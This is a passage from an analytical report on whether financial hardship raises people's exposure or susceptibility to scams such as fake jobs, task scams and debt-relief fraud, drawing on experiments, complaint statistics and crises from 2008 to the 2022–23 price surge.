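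No experiment appears to have tested that assumption by making people short of money, or making them feel short of it, and then measuring whether they complied with a realistic scam. The closest is a new version of the blueberry game that tho Pesch and colleagues ran with 174 players. On each of the first ten levels, every player could give up shots to insure against a "drought" that might destroy points later. Eight of the policies were worth taking. The other two, which the researchers called scams, required players to give up more than they would get back on average.

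Poor players bought an average of 4.74 of the eight good policies and rich players 4.92, a negligible difference. But poor players were significantly less likely to buy the scam policies. A general reluctance to spend scarce shots would not explain this, because it would have reduced purchases of the good policies too. The result counts against the idea that shortage alone makes people careless with bad offers. However, a bad offer in a game differs greatly from a fraud, in which someone lies about the offer and pressures the target to accept it.

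Money trouble might also make people more likely to accept an offer by leaving them agitated when it arrives. In the experiment in rural China described in *Scarcity, cognition, and health decision-making*, people who read about hard financial problems reported much more worry and stress than those who read easier versions. In *A MOMENT'S NOTICE*, a report on a survey for the American organisation AARP, Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues (2022) found that people who had lost money to a scam reported an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for others who had encountered scams. Those who had lost money also described stronger emotional arousal. However, they reported 58 per cent more encounters with fraud, so greater exposure may explain part of the difference. They may also remember the encounter as more emotional than it felt at the time.

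Fraudsters often create urgency themselves by setting a deadline. *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility* cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which time limits in fraudulent messages made college students more likely to respond. In *Call to Claim your Prize*, Wood, Liu and colleagues found no such effect, although the deadline they used may have been too distant to create pressure.

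Wood and colleagues based their prize letter on 25 letters that had fooled real victims, and asked 211 American adults online how likely they were to call a number to "activate" their winnings. Nearly half (48.8 per cent) said they were at least somewhat likely to call, although 61 per cent said the letter might be a scam. In a second experiment with 291 people, some versions of the letter asked for a fee of $5 or $100, and 25.7 per cent overall were willing to respond. People were less willing when there was a fee, but a $100 fee deterred them only slightly more than a $5 fee.

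In both experiments, people were more willing to call when they saw more benefit in the offer and less willing when they saw more risk. In the first experiment, less educated people were also more willing to call, but income, financial status and employment did not predict willingness. That experiment is the nearest thing to a direct test of whether hardship makes people more willing to answer a scam, and it found no link. However, a sample of 211 could detect only a fairly strong link, and a surprise prize has no particular appeal for someone who needs a job or a loan. People also risk nothing by saying in a survey that they would call.

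### Impaired judgement or a reasoned gamble

People with few options may suspect that a letter is fraudulent and still answer it because they decide that the offer is worth the risk. The title of a 2026 study of scam victims, *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, is a quotation that describes this state of mind.

Two people can judge a lender equally well and still make opposite choices about its offer. Suppose a tenant faces eviction on Friday and a lender offers her a loan for an upfront fee of $100. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the lender is genuine. If avoiding eviction is worth $5,000 to her, paying the fee has an expected benefit of $500, and she should pay as long as she thinks the chance is above 2 per cent. Her neighbour also puts the chance at 10 per cent, but he can borrow from a bank, so the same loan would save him only $400. He should refuse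 unless he thinks the chance is above 25 per cent.

This doesn't excuse the fraudster, who lied to raise her estimate to 10 per cent when the true chance is zero. Hardship doesn't always favour a gamble, either. Losing $100 hurts the tenant more than her neighbour, so if she didn't need the loan urgently, she would have reason to be more careful than he is. De Almeida and colleagues left measures of risk-taking and impatience out of their meta-analysis because how much risk it is rational to take depends on how much money a person has, and a smaller sum today may be the only workable choice for someone with an urgent need.

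People were more willing to call when they saw greater benefits and lower risks, which is consistent with a gamble. But people who had already decided to call may have rated the benefits higher to justify it, so this doesn't prove that they were gambling. The link between over-indebtedness and debt-related fraud in Anderson's survey is also consistent with a gamble.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing people both fraudulent and genuine offers. Impaired judgement should make people worse at telling the offers apart, so they accept more frauds and turn down more genuine offers. People who gamble out of need should accept more of both. The poor players in the insurance game fit neither pattern, because they bought as many good policies as the rich players and fewer bad ones.

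The two explanations also call for different responses. If the tenant is distracted, a prompt at the moment of payment or an enforced delay could help her notice what she would have seen on a calmer day. If she is gambling, she already suspects a scam, and a general warning adds little. Even if it halved her estimate of the chance that the lender is genuine, from 10 to 5 per cent, she would still be above the 2 per cent threshold for refusing. She would need specific information, such as confirmation from the regulator that the lender does not exist, or an alternative to the gamble, such as an emergency grant. A delay would help her only if she could use the time to find either.

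General advice about scams can also make people suspicious of genuine messages. Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023), in *Can you spot a scam?*, asked 1,000 people in Kenya to sort 12 text messages into scams and genuine messages. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half saw common tips, such as looking out for spelling mistakes and requests for a PIN. The tips helped people identify more scams, but also led them to mistake more genuine messages for scams. Their overall ability to tell the two apart did not improve significantly, although they became more confident. Only people with more education or more experience of digital financial services became better at the task. For someone with few options, rejecting a genuine offer of work or credit can also do harm.

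Some people in financial trouble may never read a fraud warning. Hilbert followed a representative Dutch panel over 22 months and found that financial scarcity was associated over time with avoiding financial decisions and information. People who leave their bills unopened may also leave a bank's letter about fraud unopened, so a warning on the payment screen has a better chance of reaching them.

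## How hardship sends people towards fraudulent offers

Hardship can lead people to fraudulent offers even if it doesn't impair their judgement, because they now need to hear from strangers they could previously ignore. Someone with a secure job can delete every message from an unknown recruiter and lose almost nothing. After a layoff, the same person applies for dozens of jobs and has to open these messages because any of them could be a reply. People who fall behind on bills start answering lenders, and people who claim benefits start filling in forms that ask for their bank details.

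Suppose an employed person receives one genuine message from a recruiter and nine fake ones in a month, while a job seeker receives ten genuine and fifteen fake. Neither can tell them apart, and both reply whenever a message has at least a 20 per cent chance of being genuine. For the employed person the chance is 10 per cent, so she ignores them all. For the job seeker it is 40 per cent, so he answers all 25, including the fifteen fakes. In the harm equation, his exposure is higher than hers, at fifteen fraudulent approaches rather than nine. His susceptibility is probably higher too, although he follows the same rule and is no worse at spotting a fake.

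Kati Daffan, an official at the FTC, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that most people who lose money to scammers are "behaving pretty rationally". She explained that scammers are sophisticated and keep changing their tactics. Victims' inexperience probably helps scammers too. A person who has never freelanced, negotiated a debt or claimed a benefit does not know which requests are normal.

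### What people wrote while a scam was under way

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from *It didn't feel right but I needed a job so desperately*, a study by Google researchers of requests for help on Reddit. They began with 637,600 posts from 134 communities, written between December 2023 and December 2024. A language model picked out 13,800 that probably concerned help with scams, and the researchers narrowed these to 405 posts about 12 kinds of scam. Four coders recorded the scammer's tactics, the target's emotions and circumstances, and the help the writer wanted. Fake jobs accounted for 56 of the 405 posts, invented debts for 45, and bogus prizes and grants for 30.

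Some people who were short of money went ahead with offers without first checking whether they were genuine. A supposed HR department had asked the job seeker quoted in the paper's title to send details to an odd email address. Others lacked the time or mental space to investigate. The researchers think hope led people to explain away warning signs, but many of these posts are also consistent with people taking a reasoned gamble because they had few alternatives.

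The study shows how hardship can lead people to fraudulent offers, but not how often it does. The researchers chose posts for variety, so the counts don't measure how common each scam is. They also had no comparison group of financially secure people who received the same offers.

The posts suggest that many people ask for help late. Only 75 came from people still deciding whether to respond to a scammer, while 186 concerned people who had already suffered harm and wanted to prevent more.

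### Fake jobs

In the usual fake-job scheme, a supposed recruiter contacts someone, interviews them briefly and offers them the job. The recruiter then asks for identity documents and bank details, which a real employer would also need in order to pay wages. Later, the recruiter asks for money, supposedly for training, equipment or tax. One freelancer in the Google study finished a transcription project and was then told he had to pay $150 in tax to receive his $1,600.

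Some victims pay no fee but work for nothing, or become money mules, who move stolen money for criminals. ConsumerAffairs also lists reshipping jobs among the schemes. Unwitting mules can get into legal trouble. This is especially dangerous for people with criminal records, who may have taken the job because few employers would hire them.

An applicant can stop the scheme early by contacting the employer through its own website before sending any documents. They can also stop when asked for a fee, which is a clearer sign of fraud because legitimate employers do not charge applicants. The Google researchers suggest that job sites show a warning when a recruiter asks for money or personal data, worded so that it does not discourage people from pursuing genuine work. Someone who has already sent documents needs different help, such as advice on protecting their bank account and credit record.

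### Task scams

A task scam offers easy online work, such as liking videos or rating products, and then makes the worker pay to continue. According to the FTC, it usually starts with an unexpected text or WhatsApp message that gives few details. Targets join an app that shows a growing balance of commissions, often for sets of 40 tasks, and many receive small payouts at first. Then they must pay a deposit to finish a set and withdraw their earnings. If they hesitate, the scammers may invite them to a group chat where fake workers describe their success.

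A cautious person might test the job by trying to withdraw some money before putting in more, but the scammers defeat this precaution by making small payouts. Eunice Hovland told AARP that she got back more than her first $200 and used the money to help with household bills. She was at home and wanted to contribute during a hard time, so a rise in prices could send people towards these offers even if nobody loses a job.

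A researcher at the security firm Infoblox played along with one scheme and received the first demand for money after a "lucky" order, which paid ten times the normal commission, left the account's balance too low. The researcher's contact, who called herself Maria, covered the shortfall that time and showed the researcher how to make deposits.

Each deposit can look worthwhile on its own. If the app shows earnings of $400 and demands $100 to release them, the victim expects to receive $500. After she pays, the app may show $900 and demand $300. Synovus' *Job Offer or Fraud* describes a woman it calls Rachel, who put in $3,000, received more commissions and later deposited $110,000 in a single week. She lost both the deposit and the commissions.

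The best time to stop a task scam is therefore before the first deposit. Once victims see a large balance on the screen, they must also accept that the money was never there. The FTC's rule is never to pay anyone in order to get paid, which works however convincing the earlier payouts were. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange could show this rule on its payment screen.

*Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (Anagha, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) looked for signals that precede payment by surveying 91 people, whose average age was about 22, recruited through a university in Hyderabad, India. In the previous year, 37 of them had received a suspicious job or internship offer, and only three had reported it to an authority or platform.

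The paper's main finding is that people under time pressure were more likely to pay. Of the 11 people who described time pressure, four paid, while none of the other 26 did. However, the paper also reports that 16 of the 37 paid. The four may be only the payers who disclosed an amount, since that group also numbered four. If the 12 missing payers were all under no time pressure, the payment rate would be 46 per cent without time pressure and 36 per cent with it, the reverse of the published result. The same discrepancy undermines the paper's finding that everyone who paid was financially vulnerable.

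Anagha and colleagues used the larger count to examine sunk costs, the time and effort that people had already put in. Nine of the 15 people who said such costs had influenced them paid, compared with seven of the other 22. This fits the way task scams work, but the difference could easily be chance in so small a sample.

### Debt and mortgage relief for an advance fee

People with unmanageable debts want lower payments, and homeowners who have fallen behind on their mortgages want to keep their homes. A fraudulent relief firm promises to negotiate with the lender and charges in advance. It may also tell customers to stop paying or contacting the lender, and without that contact they are less likely to discover that nobody has negotiated anything.

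Besides losing the fee, a homeowner who pays a fraudulent relief firm can fall further behind on her mortgage. Suppose her monthly payment is $1,500 and she is two months behind. For three months she pays the firm $1,000 a month and the lender nothing, so her arrears grow from $3,000 to $7,500. If she had sent that money to the lender instead, her arrears would have grown to only $4,500. She has also lost three months in which she could have asked for a repayment plan.

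US rules generally forbid firms that sell debt relief by phone from collecting a fee before they have settled a debt. Mortgage relief firms generally cannot charge until the homeowner has accepted a written offer from the lender. A demand for advance payment is therefore a strong warning sign, and it appears before the customer has lost anything. Calling the lender can also expose the fraud, and may get the customer the help that the firm was pretending to sell.

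Debt also makes false demands more believable. Someone who has never borrowed knows that a collector's claim is wrong, but one poster in the Google study was getting calls about a debt paid long ago and worried about having no proof. Targets can stop this scheme by asking for written evidence before they pay, but many who tried to check a demand with their bank, a credit bureau or a government body struggled to get an answer.

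### Imitation of benefit and relief agencies

People who claim a benefit expect to give the agency their name, social security number and bank details. A fraudster who imitates the agency asks for the same details, and can use them to open accounts or try to divert payments. Other fraudsters ask for a fee to release a grant. One offered a person in the Google study $1,200 towards medical bills in return for a $30 transaction fee. The study cites earlier work which found that people who depend on public services get used to entering sensitive data on websites, and so may be less wary of a fake one.

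Fear of the authorities can also make an impersonation of them more convincing. The Google researchers use the term "legal precarity" to describe the situation of people at risk because of their immigration status, a past prison sentence or a court judgment. One poster described someone with old court fines who received a letter resembling a summons. It named no judge and gave no reason, but the person called the number straight away, and days later money disappeared from their bank account. Many people in this position hesitate to seek official help, and some cannot read such a letter well enough to challenge it.

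The safest way for a claimant to interrupt the scheme is to contact the agency before giving any details, using a website or phone number they found themselves. This is harder when the real agency is slow to answer. If the claimant has already shared bank details, the bank may be able to stop a withdrawal, and the agency can check any request to send the benefit to a new account.

Official figures show a rise in government impersonation but do not count fake benefit agencies separately. Complaints to the FBI rose from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses almost doubled to $797.9 million, according to Security Point Break (2026). The FTC (2026) recorded a 40 per cent increase in reports and attributed it partly to texts about unpaid road tolls. Those texts could fool any driver, so the increase is weak evidence that hardship is sending more people to fake benefit agencies.

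### Why reported job-scam losses rose

Reported US losses to fake jobs and fake employment agencies rose from $90 million in 2020 to $501 million in 2024, according to a March 2025 FTC announcement. The FTC later put the 2024 figure at over $513 million. *Job scams are soaring. Newly laid-off workers could be targets* (Singletary, 2025) notes that the number of reports grew from 38,000 to 105,000 over the same period. The average loss per report therefore doubled, from about $2,400 to $4,800.

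ABC7's *Scam texts targeting people looking for jobs are on the rise* reported an FTC warning that economic worries could lead more people to fall for fake job offers. However, the annual figures do not show that losses track unemployment.

| Year | Average US unemployment | Job-scam losses reported to the FTC | Task scams as a share of job-scam reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8.1% | $90 million | 0% |
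| 2021 | 5.3% | $131 million | 0.6% |
| 2022 | 3.6% | $179 million | 1.6% |
| 2023 | 3.6% | $286 million | 5.6% |
| 2024 | 4.0% | $501 million | 38.8% (first half) |

Losses were lowest when unemployment was highest, and tripled as unemployment fell by more than half. This trend could mask a smaller effect of unemployment, but job-scam complaints also barely change with local employment.

Comparisons between states seem to support the unemployment explanation more. SmartAsset's *Where job scams happen most* (2026) found that Nevada had both the highest unemployment and the highest rate of job-scam reports in 2025, at about 502 per million residents. The six states with the lowest rates of reports all had unemployment well below the national average. But reports rose in every state, and the largest increase, nearly 85 per cent, was in South Dakota, where unemployment is very low. Nevada also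 differs from other states in many ways besides unemployment.

Much of the rise in job-scam losses reflects the growth of fraud in general. Reported losses from all fraud roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2024. If job-scam losses had grown at the same rate, they would have reached about $360 million in 2024. The remaining $140 million or so of that year's total needs an explanation specific to job scams.

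Task scams are a likely cause of the growth in job-scam reports in 2024. The FTC estimated their share by reading a random sample of 500 job-scam reports for each year. Its figures imply about 84,000 reports of other job scams in 2023, but only about 63,000 a year at the rate of early 2024. If more desperate job seekers had caused the increase, reports of other job scams should have risen too. Instead, those reports fell, and the growth came from task scams, which reach people through messaging apps.

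Cryptocurrency payments made a smaller contribution to the growth in job-scam losses. Losses paid this way were about $21 million in 2023 and $41 million in the first half of 2024. At an annual rate, that increase accounts for a little under two-fifths of the growth, although victims may not always state how they paid.

Neither explanation accounts for the rise in losses before 2023, when task scams were rare. Remote work may have contributed by making it normal to accept a job without meeting the employer. Gilbert Michaud, a workforce researcher quoted by SmartAsset, links the spread of job scams to remote and hybrid work, but the annual totals are not enough to test this. AI-generated recruiters and listings may also have contributed in the later years.

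Most counts continued to rise in 2025. Losses in the first half of the year were almost $300 million, with reports up 19 per cent on a year earlier, according to *FTC data confirms job offer text scams are 4 times more common* (Merritt, 2025). For the full year, the FBI recorded nearly 25,000 employment-fraud complaints, according to Florida Daily's *Florida Job Scams on the Rise*, up from 20,044 in 2024. Losses rose 37 per cent to $362.9 million. In Florida, 42 per cent of the complaints involved cryptocurrency.

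Other organisations' counts of job scam reports moved in different directions. Reports to the BBB doubled in 2025, according to Bossier Press-Tribune's *BBB® Employment Scams Study Reveals Soaring Numbers*. But reports to the Identity Theft Resource Center's helpline were down by a third on 2024, according to its *Online Job Scams Remain One of the the Most Reported Scams*. In Australia, where unemployment changed little, HCAMag's *Job and employment scams doubled in 2025* describes a surge in reports that peaked in June and then subsided.

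## How fraud has moved with the economy

Comparing places within one country is a better test of whether unemployment raises fraud than following national totals, because so much else changes from year to year. If unemployment does raise fraud, complaints should grow faster in cities that lose more jobs. Raval and Rosenbaum made this comparison across the United States in *The Cyclicality of Fraud*, using ten sets of complaint data, the oldest starting in 2001.

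The broadest set is the FTC's Consumer Sentinel. Raval and Rosenbaum, who work at the FTC, also analysed four of its parts separately: complaints to the FTC itself, to the BBB, to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which oversees financial products, and to money-transfer firms. The other five sets cover identity theft, unwanted sales calls, telecoms problems, online crime reported to the FBI, and one money-transfer company's own records. Some of the ten sets overlap, so they aren't ten independent tests.

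### Complaints in places that lose jobs

Raval and Rosenbaum used a Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts, to relate the number of complaints in each area and year to the number of jobs there, after adjusting for population. An area effect removes each place's usual level of complaints, so a city whose residents always complain a lot does not distort the result. A year effect removes changes common to the whole country that year. Suppose employment falls by 8 per cent in one city and by 3 per cent in cities generally, while complaints rise by 12 per cent in that city and 10 per cent generally. The regression uses only the differences, so an extra 5 per cent fall in employment goes with an extra 2 per cent rise in complaints, an elasticity of about −0.4.

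Total complaints showed no consistent relationship with the economic cycle. Raval and Rosenbaum pooled the ten datasets and estimated the elasticity in four ways, using either states or metropolitan areas, with or without a separate long-term trend for each area. The estimates ranged from −0.51 to 0.23, and only −0.51 differed significantly from zero.

Some kinds of complaint changed much more. The table gives estimates for metropolitan areas and the change each estimate implies if local employment falls by 5 per cent, slightly less than American employment fell during the Great Recession.

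| Subject of complaint | Elasticity | Change if employment falls 5% | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investments | 2.76 | −13% | −17% to −9% |
| Money transfers (2012–2022) | 2.31 | −11% | −14% to −9% |
| Prizes and lotteries | 0.59 | −3% | −5% to −1% |
| Everything in Consumer Sentinel | 0.14 | −1% | −2% to 0% |
| Imposters | 0.12 | −1% | −3% to 2% |
| Job offers and business opportunities | −0.08 | 0% | −3% to 4% |
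| Banks and lenders | −0.93 | 5% | 2% to 8% |
| Identity theft | −1.84 | 10% | 6% to 14% |
| Telemarketing | −2.77 | 15% | 6% to 26% |
| Debt collection | −5.55 | 33% | 22% to 45% |

In this model, complaints are proportional to employment raised to the power of the elasticity. A 5 per cent fall in employment therefore raises debt collection complaints by 33 per cent, since 0.95 to the power of −5.55 is 1.33. Multiplying 5.55 by 5 would give 28 per cent, which is too low because the effect compounds.

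Raval and Rosenbaum attribute the fall in complaints about investments and money transfers to lower incomes, which leave people with less to invest or send. The differences by size of loss fit this explanation. The elasticity was 1.55 for complaints about losses above $10,000 and −0.58 for those about losses of up to $100. A 5 per cent fall in employment would therefore cut complaints about large losses by 8 per cent and raise those about small losses by 3 per cent. Since large losses make up most of the money lost, a local recession could reduce the total that people report losing even if the number of complaints barely changed.

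The result for job offers fits poorly with the idea that layoffs lead to more job scams, but the FTC's category combines job offers with business opportunities, which cost money to join. If people short of cash bought fewer business opportunities but answered more fake job offers, the two changes could cancel out.

Raval and Rosenbaum describe complaints from younger people as acyclical and those from people over 60 as countercyclical, with an elasticity of −0.34. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out zero, although the state-level figure of −0.81 is stronger. Many people over 60 have no job to lose, so their own unemployment is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

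### What the elasticities leave out

The largest elasticity in the table, for debt collection complaints, is the least informative about fraud. The FTC files these complaints under "Other", not "Fraud", and many concern real collectors pursuing real debts. More people fall behind on their debts in a recession, so collectors contact more people. Raval and Rosenbaum examined sixteen subjects, but not debt relief or mortgage relief. These belong to the group of frauds for which Anderson found the clearest link with over-indebtedness, so there is no separate estimate for the complaints most likely to rise in a recession.

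People who lose their jobs may complain more readily, which could account for some of the increases. This cannot explain why investment complaints fell, and they might have fallen further without it. If a general rise in willingness to complain had caused the whole 33 per cent increase in debt collection complaints, complaints about imposters and job offers should also have risen, but they hardly moved.

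Telemarketing complaints give a clearer reason to be cautious about the data. Those made to Consumer Sentinel rose where jobs disappeared, but complaints about unwanted sales calls to the Do Not Call registry did not. At least one of the two sources probably reflects changes in who complains and where.

The estimates for separate subjects use complaints from 2014 onwards, so the only recession they cover is the COVID-19 recession. One company's money transfer records offer a rough check, because they run from 2004 to 2014 and include the 2008 crisis. The elasticity in those records was 0.57, which is in the same direction as the later estimate of 2.31 but about a quarter of the size. The metropolitan data also stop in 2022, before generative AI was widely available to fraudsters.

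The year effect can also hide a national recession's effect on fraud. If a recession led fraudsters to send more messages to everyone, people in cities with plenty of jobs would receive them too. The regression would then count the increase as part of the year effect, not as an effect of unemployment. Detecting this kind of effect requires looking at whole countries during particular crises, even though much else changes at the same time.

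### The 2008 financial crisis

The Internet Crime Complaint Center's *2009 Internet Crime Report* (2010) records 336,655 complaints for 2009, 22 per cent more than in 2008. Losses more than doubled, from $264.6 million to $559.7 million. PropertyCasualty360's *When recession strikes, fraud spikes* (2022) presents these increases and another in 2020 as a pattern of fraud rising in recessions.

Much of the 2009 increase may have come from the way the FBI's centre collected complaints. On 1 January 2009 it introduced a redesigned questionnaire and new categories. Raval and Rosenbaum cite evidence that a similar change, a redesign of the FTC's complaint website, substantially increased complaints. About 56,000 of the 2009 complaints, or 16.6 per cent, concerned emails from scammers pretending to be from the FBI. That is almost as many as the whole increase of 61,000. Most of the people who reported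 these emails had lost nothing and wanted to warn the FBI.

The doubling of losses is even weaker evidence, because the Internet Crime Complaint Center counted losses only in cases it referred to law enforcement. Those referrals also doubled, from 72,940 to 146,663, so the average loss per referral rose only from about $3,600 to $3,800.

Complaints had also grown quickly in good years, rising by 67 per cent in 2004, for example. Raval and Rosenbaum compared metropolitan areas using the centre's complaints from 2001 to 2020 and found an elasticity of 0.03, which is practically zero.

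The FTC's surveys suggest the opposite of the FBI's totals, and they don't depend on victims' willingness to complain. Anderson compared the 12 frauds that interviewers asked about in essentially the same way in 2005 and 2011. The share of adults who had been victims of at least one fell from 10.7 to 9.2 per cent. This difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it is better evidence against a large increase than for a real fall. The recession had ended by 2011, but unemployment was still around 9 per cent, up from about 5 per cent in 2005.

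Two of the frauds that should appeal most to people in hardship, advance-fee loans and work-at-home schemes, became less common or stayed about the same. The share of adults who were victims of advance-fee loan fraud fell from 0.8 to 0.3 per cent, a statistically significant drop. Work-at-home fraud fell from 1.1 to 0.7 per cent and credit repair fraud rose from 0.5 to 0.7 per cent, but both changes could be due to chance.

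The comparison leaves out mortgage-relief, grant and debt-relief fraud, either because the 2005 survey did not cover them or because the questions changed. This omission is serious because the housing crisis gave fraudulent mortgage-relief firms many more potential customers, but it is too small to reverse the result. In 2011 these frauds affected 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 per cent of adults respectively. Even if none of these victims had experienced the other frauds, adding them would raise the 2011 figure only to about 10.2 per cent, still below the 2005 figure, which also excludes them.

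Anderson (2007), in *Consumer Fraud in the United States*, put the overall share of victims in 2005 at 13.5 per cent. Comparing that with the 10.8 per cent for 2011 would exaggerate the decline, because the two surveys covered different lists of frauds.

Officials outside the United States also expected the crisis to bring more fraud. Taylor (2009), in *Scammers emerge from crisis*, reported that Peter Kell, chair of the Australasian Consumer Fraud Taskforce, believed the crisis had already caused a significant increase in scams. But Levi and Smith (2011), in *Fraud vulnerabilities and the global financial crisis*, found no evidence that it had done much to raise the level or cost of fraud in Australia or elsewhere. They warned that most fraud statistics were too poor to show whether it had. Australia's downturn was also mild, with the unemployment rate rising by only 1.3 percentage points,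 so fraud there might not show the effect of a more severe shock.

Payment card fraud, for which the data are better, fell in Britain during the downturn, and Levi and Smith attribute the fall to prevention. Australian card fraud also fell in 2010, except in transactions where the card was not present. They think this was probably because of the introduction of chip-and-PIN cards. A change in security can outweigh any effect of the economy.

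The pattern in police records is less clear. Levi and Smith (2021), in *Fraud and its relationship to pandemics and economic crises*, report that Australian police recorded 438 fraud offences per 100,000 people in 2008–09 and 390 in 2010–11, but 571 in 2015–16. They attribute the later rise partly to delays in processing cases and partly to the downturn's effect on people's motives for fraud. A delay of a year or two is plausible, but a rise lasting until 2016 probably has other causes as well.

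Their longer series, of fraud convictions in the lower courts of New South Wales, has a similar problem. Convictions rose from 26 per 100,000 people in 1925 to 42 in 1935, which fits the idea that the Great Depression increased fraud. But they also rose during the prosperous 1950s, from 23 in 1950 to 108 in 1960.

### Frauds that a crisis causes, reveals or uses as a story

A fraud discovered in a recession may have started long before it. Levi and Smith therefore distinguish between frauds that a crisis causes, frauds that it reveals, and frauds that merely use it as a story.

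An economic crisis can help to cause fraud, as when a company director lies to a bank to keep a failing business open. Levi calls this slippery-slope fraud because the director may have been honest until the business got into trouble and may still hope to repay everyone. Other fraudsters use the crisis as a pretext, for example by sending a text message that offers a fake relief payment. The same sender might have offered a fake parcel delivery a month earlier, so the new message does not necessarily increase the total amount of fraud.

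Ponzi schemes are the clearest example of fraud that a crisis reveals. The organiser pays existing investors with money from new ones and pretends it is profit. Suppose a scheme takes in $10 million a month, pays out $8 million and holds $30 million in cash. In a crisis, new investment falls to $5 million a month and worried investors withdraw $15 million a month. The cash runs out after three months, and every victim discovers the fraud at once. Complaints jump in the recession, although the organiser took most of the money during the boom. Bernard Madoff's scheme, which collapsed in December 2008, followed this pattern.

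Collapses of this kind should make investment complaints rise in bad times, but Raval and Rosenbaum found the opposite. One reason may be that a scheme with investors all over the country raises complaints everywhere at once, and their year effect removes a nationwide rise. Another possible reason is that many investment scams last only weeks or months, so victims can complain in the same year they pay.

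Albania's pyramid schemes of the 1990s were far larger in relation to the economy. About two-thirds of the population put money into them, according to Christopher Jarvis, an economist at the International Monetary Fund. At their peak, the schemes owed investors, on paper, almost half of Albania's annual output. In the autumn of 1996 one scheme promised to treble people's money in three months. People sold houses and livestock to invest. When the schemes failed over the following months, riots brought down the government, and about 2,000 people died in the violence.

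Hardship alone is a poor explanation for the boom in Albania's pyramid schemes. Output had collapsed after the end of communist rule, but it grew by more than 8 per cent a year from 1993 to 1995, and many families received money from relatives abroad. These families had cash to invest but little experience of financial markets, the banks were weak, and there was almost no regulation to protect savers. The fraud was mainly a cause of hardship rather than a result of it, since the collapse of the schemes wiped out savings and helped push the economy back into recession in 1997.

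### COVID-19: job losses, lockdowns and relief money

Complaints to the FBI rose by 69 per cent in 2020, to 791,790, while unemployment peaked at 14.7 per cent, according to PropertyCasualty360. The total alone cannot show how much of the rise came from hardship, because Americans lost jobs, stayed at home and received relief money within a few weeks that spring, and each change could have affected fraud.

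British data are better for isolating the effect of staying at home, because the government imposed and relaxed three lockdowns while its payments to furloughed workers kept unemployment from rising much above 5 per cent. *The Effect of COVID-19 Restrictions on Routine Activities and Online Crime* (Johnson and Nikolovska, 2022) used monthly figures from 2014 to 2021 for online shopping fraud, the hacking of personal accounts and doorstep fraud, in which a bogus salesman or tradesman visits the victim's home. It compared these figures with online sales and with how much people moved around.

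The two online offences rose in months when people did more online and went out less, while doorstep fraud rose when people moved around more. These results fit a change in people's exposure to fraud better than a change in their susceptibility to it. If money worries had simply made people easier to deceive, doorstep fraud should have risen during lockdowns too, unless the fall in visits hid the effect.

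The evidence from Northern Ireland is less clear. *Offline crime bounces back to pre-COVID levels, cyber stays high* found in police records that every type of fraud it covered had been rising since 2015. Online consumer fraud jumped when the third lockdown began, but most of the other changes at the start of lockdowns could have been due to chance. Johnson and Nikolovska criticise earlier work on Northern Irish data for using only the dates of lockdowns, since the change in people's activities varied from one lockdown to the next.

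Relief money probably explains much of the rise in identity theft. Raval and Rosenbaum report that identity theft complaints spiked during the pandemic, and they link the negative elasticity of identity theft to unemployment benefits and stimulus payments. A thief with a stolen social security number could claim benefits in the name of someone who still had a job. The victim didn't have to be poor, or even to have answered a message. The 10 per cent rise in the worked example is therefore not evidence that hardship makes people easier to persuade. Similar thefts could return in the next recession, because unemployment benefits expand automatically when people lose jobs.

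Governments also lost money directly. The UK's National Audit Office warned that taxpayers could lose between £15 billion and £26 billion on the Bounce Back Loan Scheme for small businesses (cited in Levi and Smith, 2022, *Fraud and pandemics*). That range includes both fraud and loans to honest firms that failed.

Levi and Smith also point out that most fraud during the pandemic was not directly related to COVID-19. Some of it depended on people having money to spend. Many households bought pets in lockdown, and in Australia reports of pet scams quintupled between 2019 and 2021.

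Zhang, Wu and colleagues argue in *Vulnerability and fraud* (2022) that the pandemic made people more vulnerable to fraud. Using US data from January to July 2020, they found that a 10 per cent increase in infections was associated with a 1.3 per cent increase in fraud complaints. The link was stronger on days with more Google searches about the pandemic, and on days with fewer about fraud. They take this as a sign that people had become more vulnerable, not just more willing to report fraud.

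However, the complaints came from an FTC collection of reports connected with COVID-19 and stimulus payments. Hardly any such reports could exist before the virus spread, so complaints and infections were bound to rise together to some extent. If fraudsters replaced fake parcel messages with fake stimulus messages, complaints in this collection would rise even if total fraud stayed the same. Infections are also a poor measure of financial hardship, because people could lose their jobs in places with few cases.

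### The price surge of 2022–23

Inflation can strain household budgets even when people keep their jobs, so elasticities with respect to employment are of little use for studying its effects. In Britain, for example, consumer price inflation reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022, while unemployment stayed close to 4 per cent.

The Crime Survey for England and Wales does not show a surge in fraud at the same time. The ONS estimated about 3.7 million incidents in the year to March 2020, before most of the pandemic's effects, about 3.5 million in the year to March 2023, when the squeeze was at its worst, and about 3.2 million the following year. The estimate then rose to 4.2 million in the year to March 2025, by which time inflation had fallen below 3 per cent. But more than half of those incidents were card and account fraud, so scams aimed at people short of money could have risen even while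 the total fell.

Banks' records of authorised push payment fraud come closer to measuring persuasion, because the victim makes the transfer. The figures below are from UK Finance, the banking industry's trade body.

| Year | Cases | Total losses | Average loss per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 196,000 | £583 million | £2,980 |
| 2022 | 207,000 | £485 million | £2,340 |
| 2023 | 232,000 | £460 million | £1,980 |

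Cases rose by 19 per cent over the two years, but total losses fell by 21 per cent because the average loss fell by a third. Losses to investment scams dropped from £172 million to £108 million, while purchase scams, in which people pay for goods that never arrive, became more common. This resembles the American pattern of fewer large losses and more small ones in places that lose jobs.

The cost of living does not explain the whole change. Banks were also adding checks on payments, and the fall in cryptocurrency prices in 2022 made one popular type of fake investment less attractive. Fraudsters did exploit the rising cost of living by sending messages that offered bogus energy rebates, but the national figures do not show whether those messages increased the number of victims or replaced other scams.

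### Where the offenders come from

A recession could also increase fraud by giving more people a reason to commit it. Raval and Rosenbaum tested for this by repeating their analysis with employment where the accused company was based, instead of where the victim lived, and got conflicting results.

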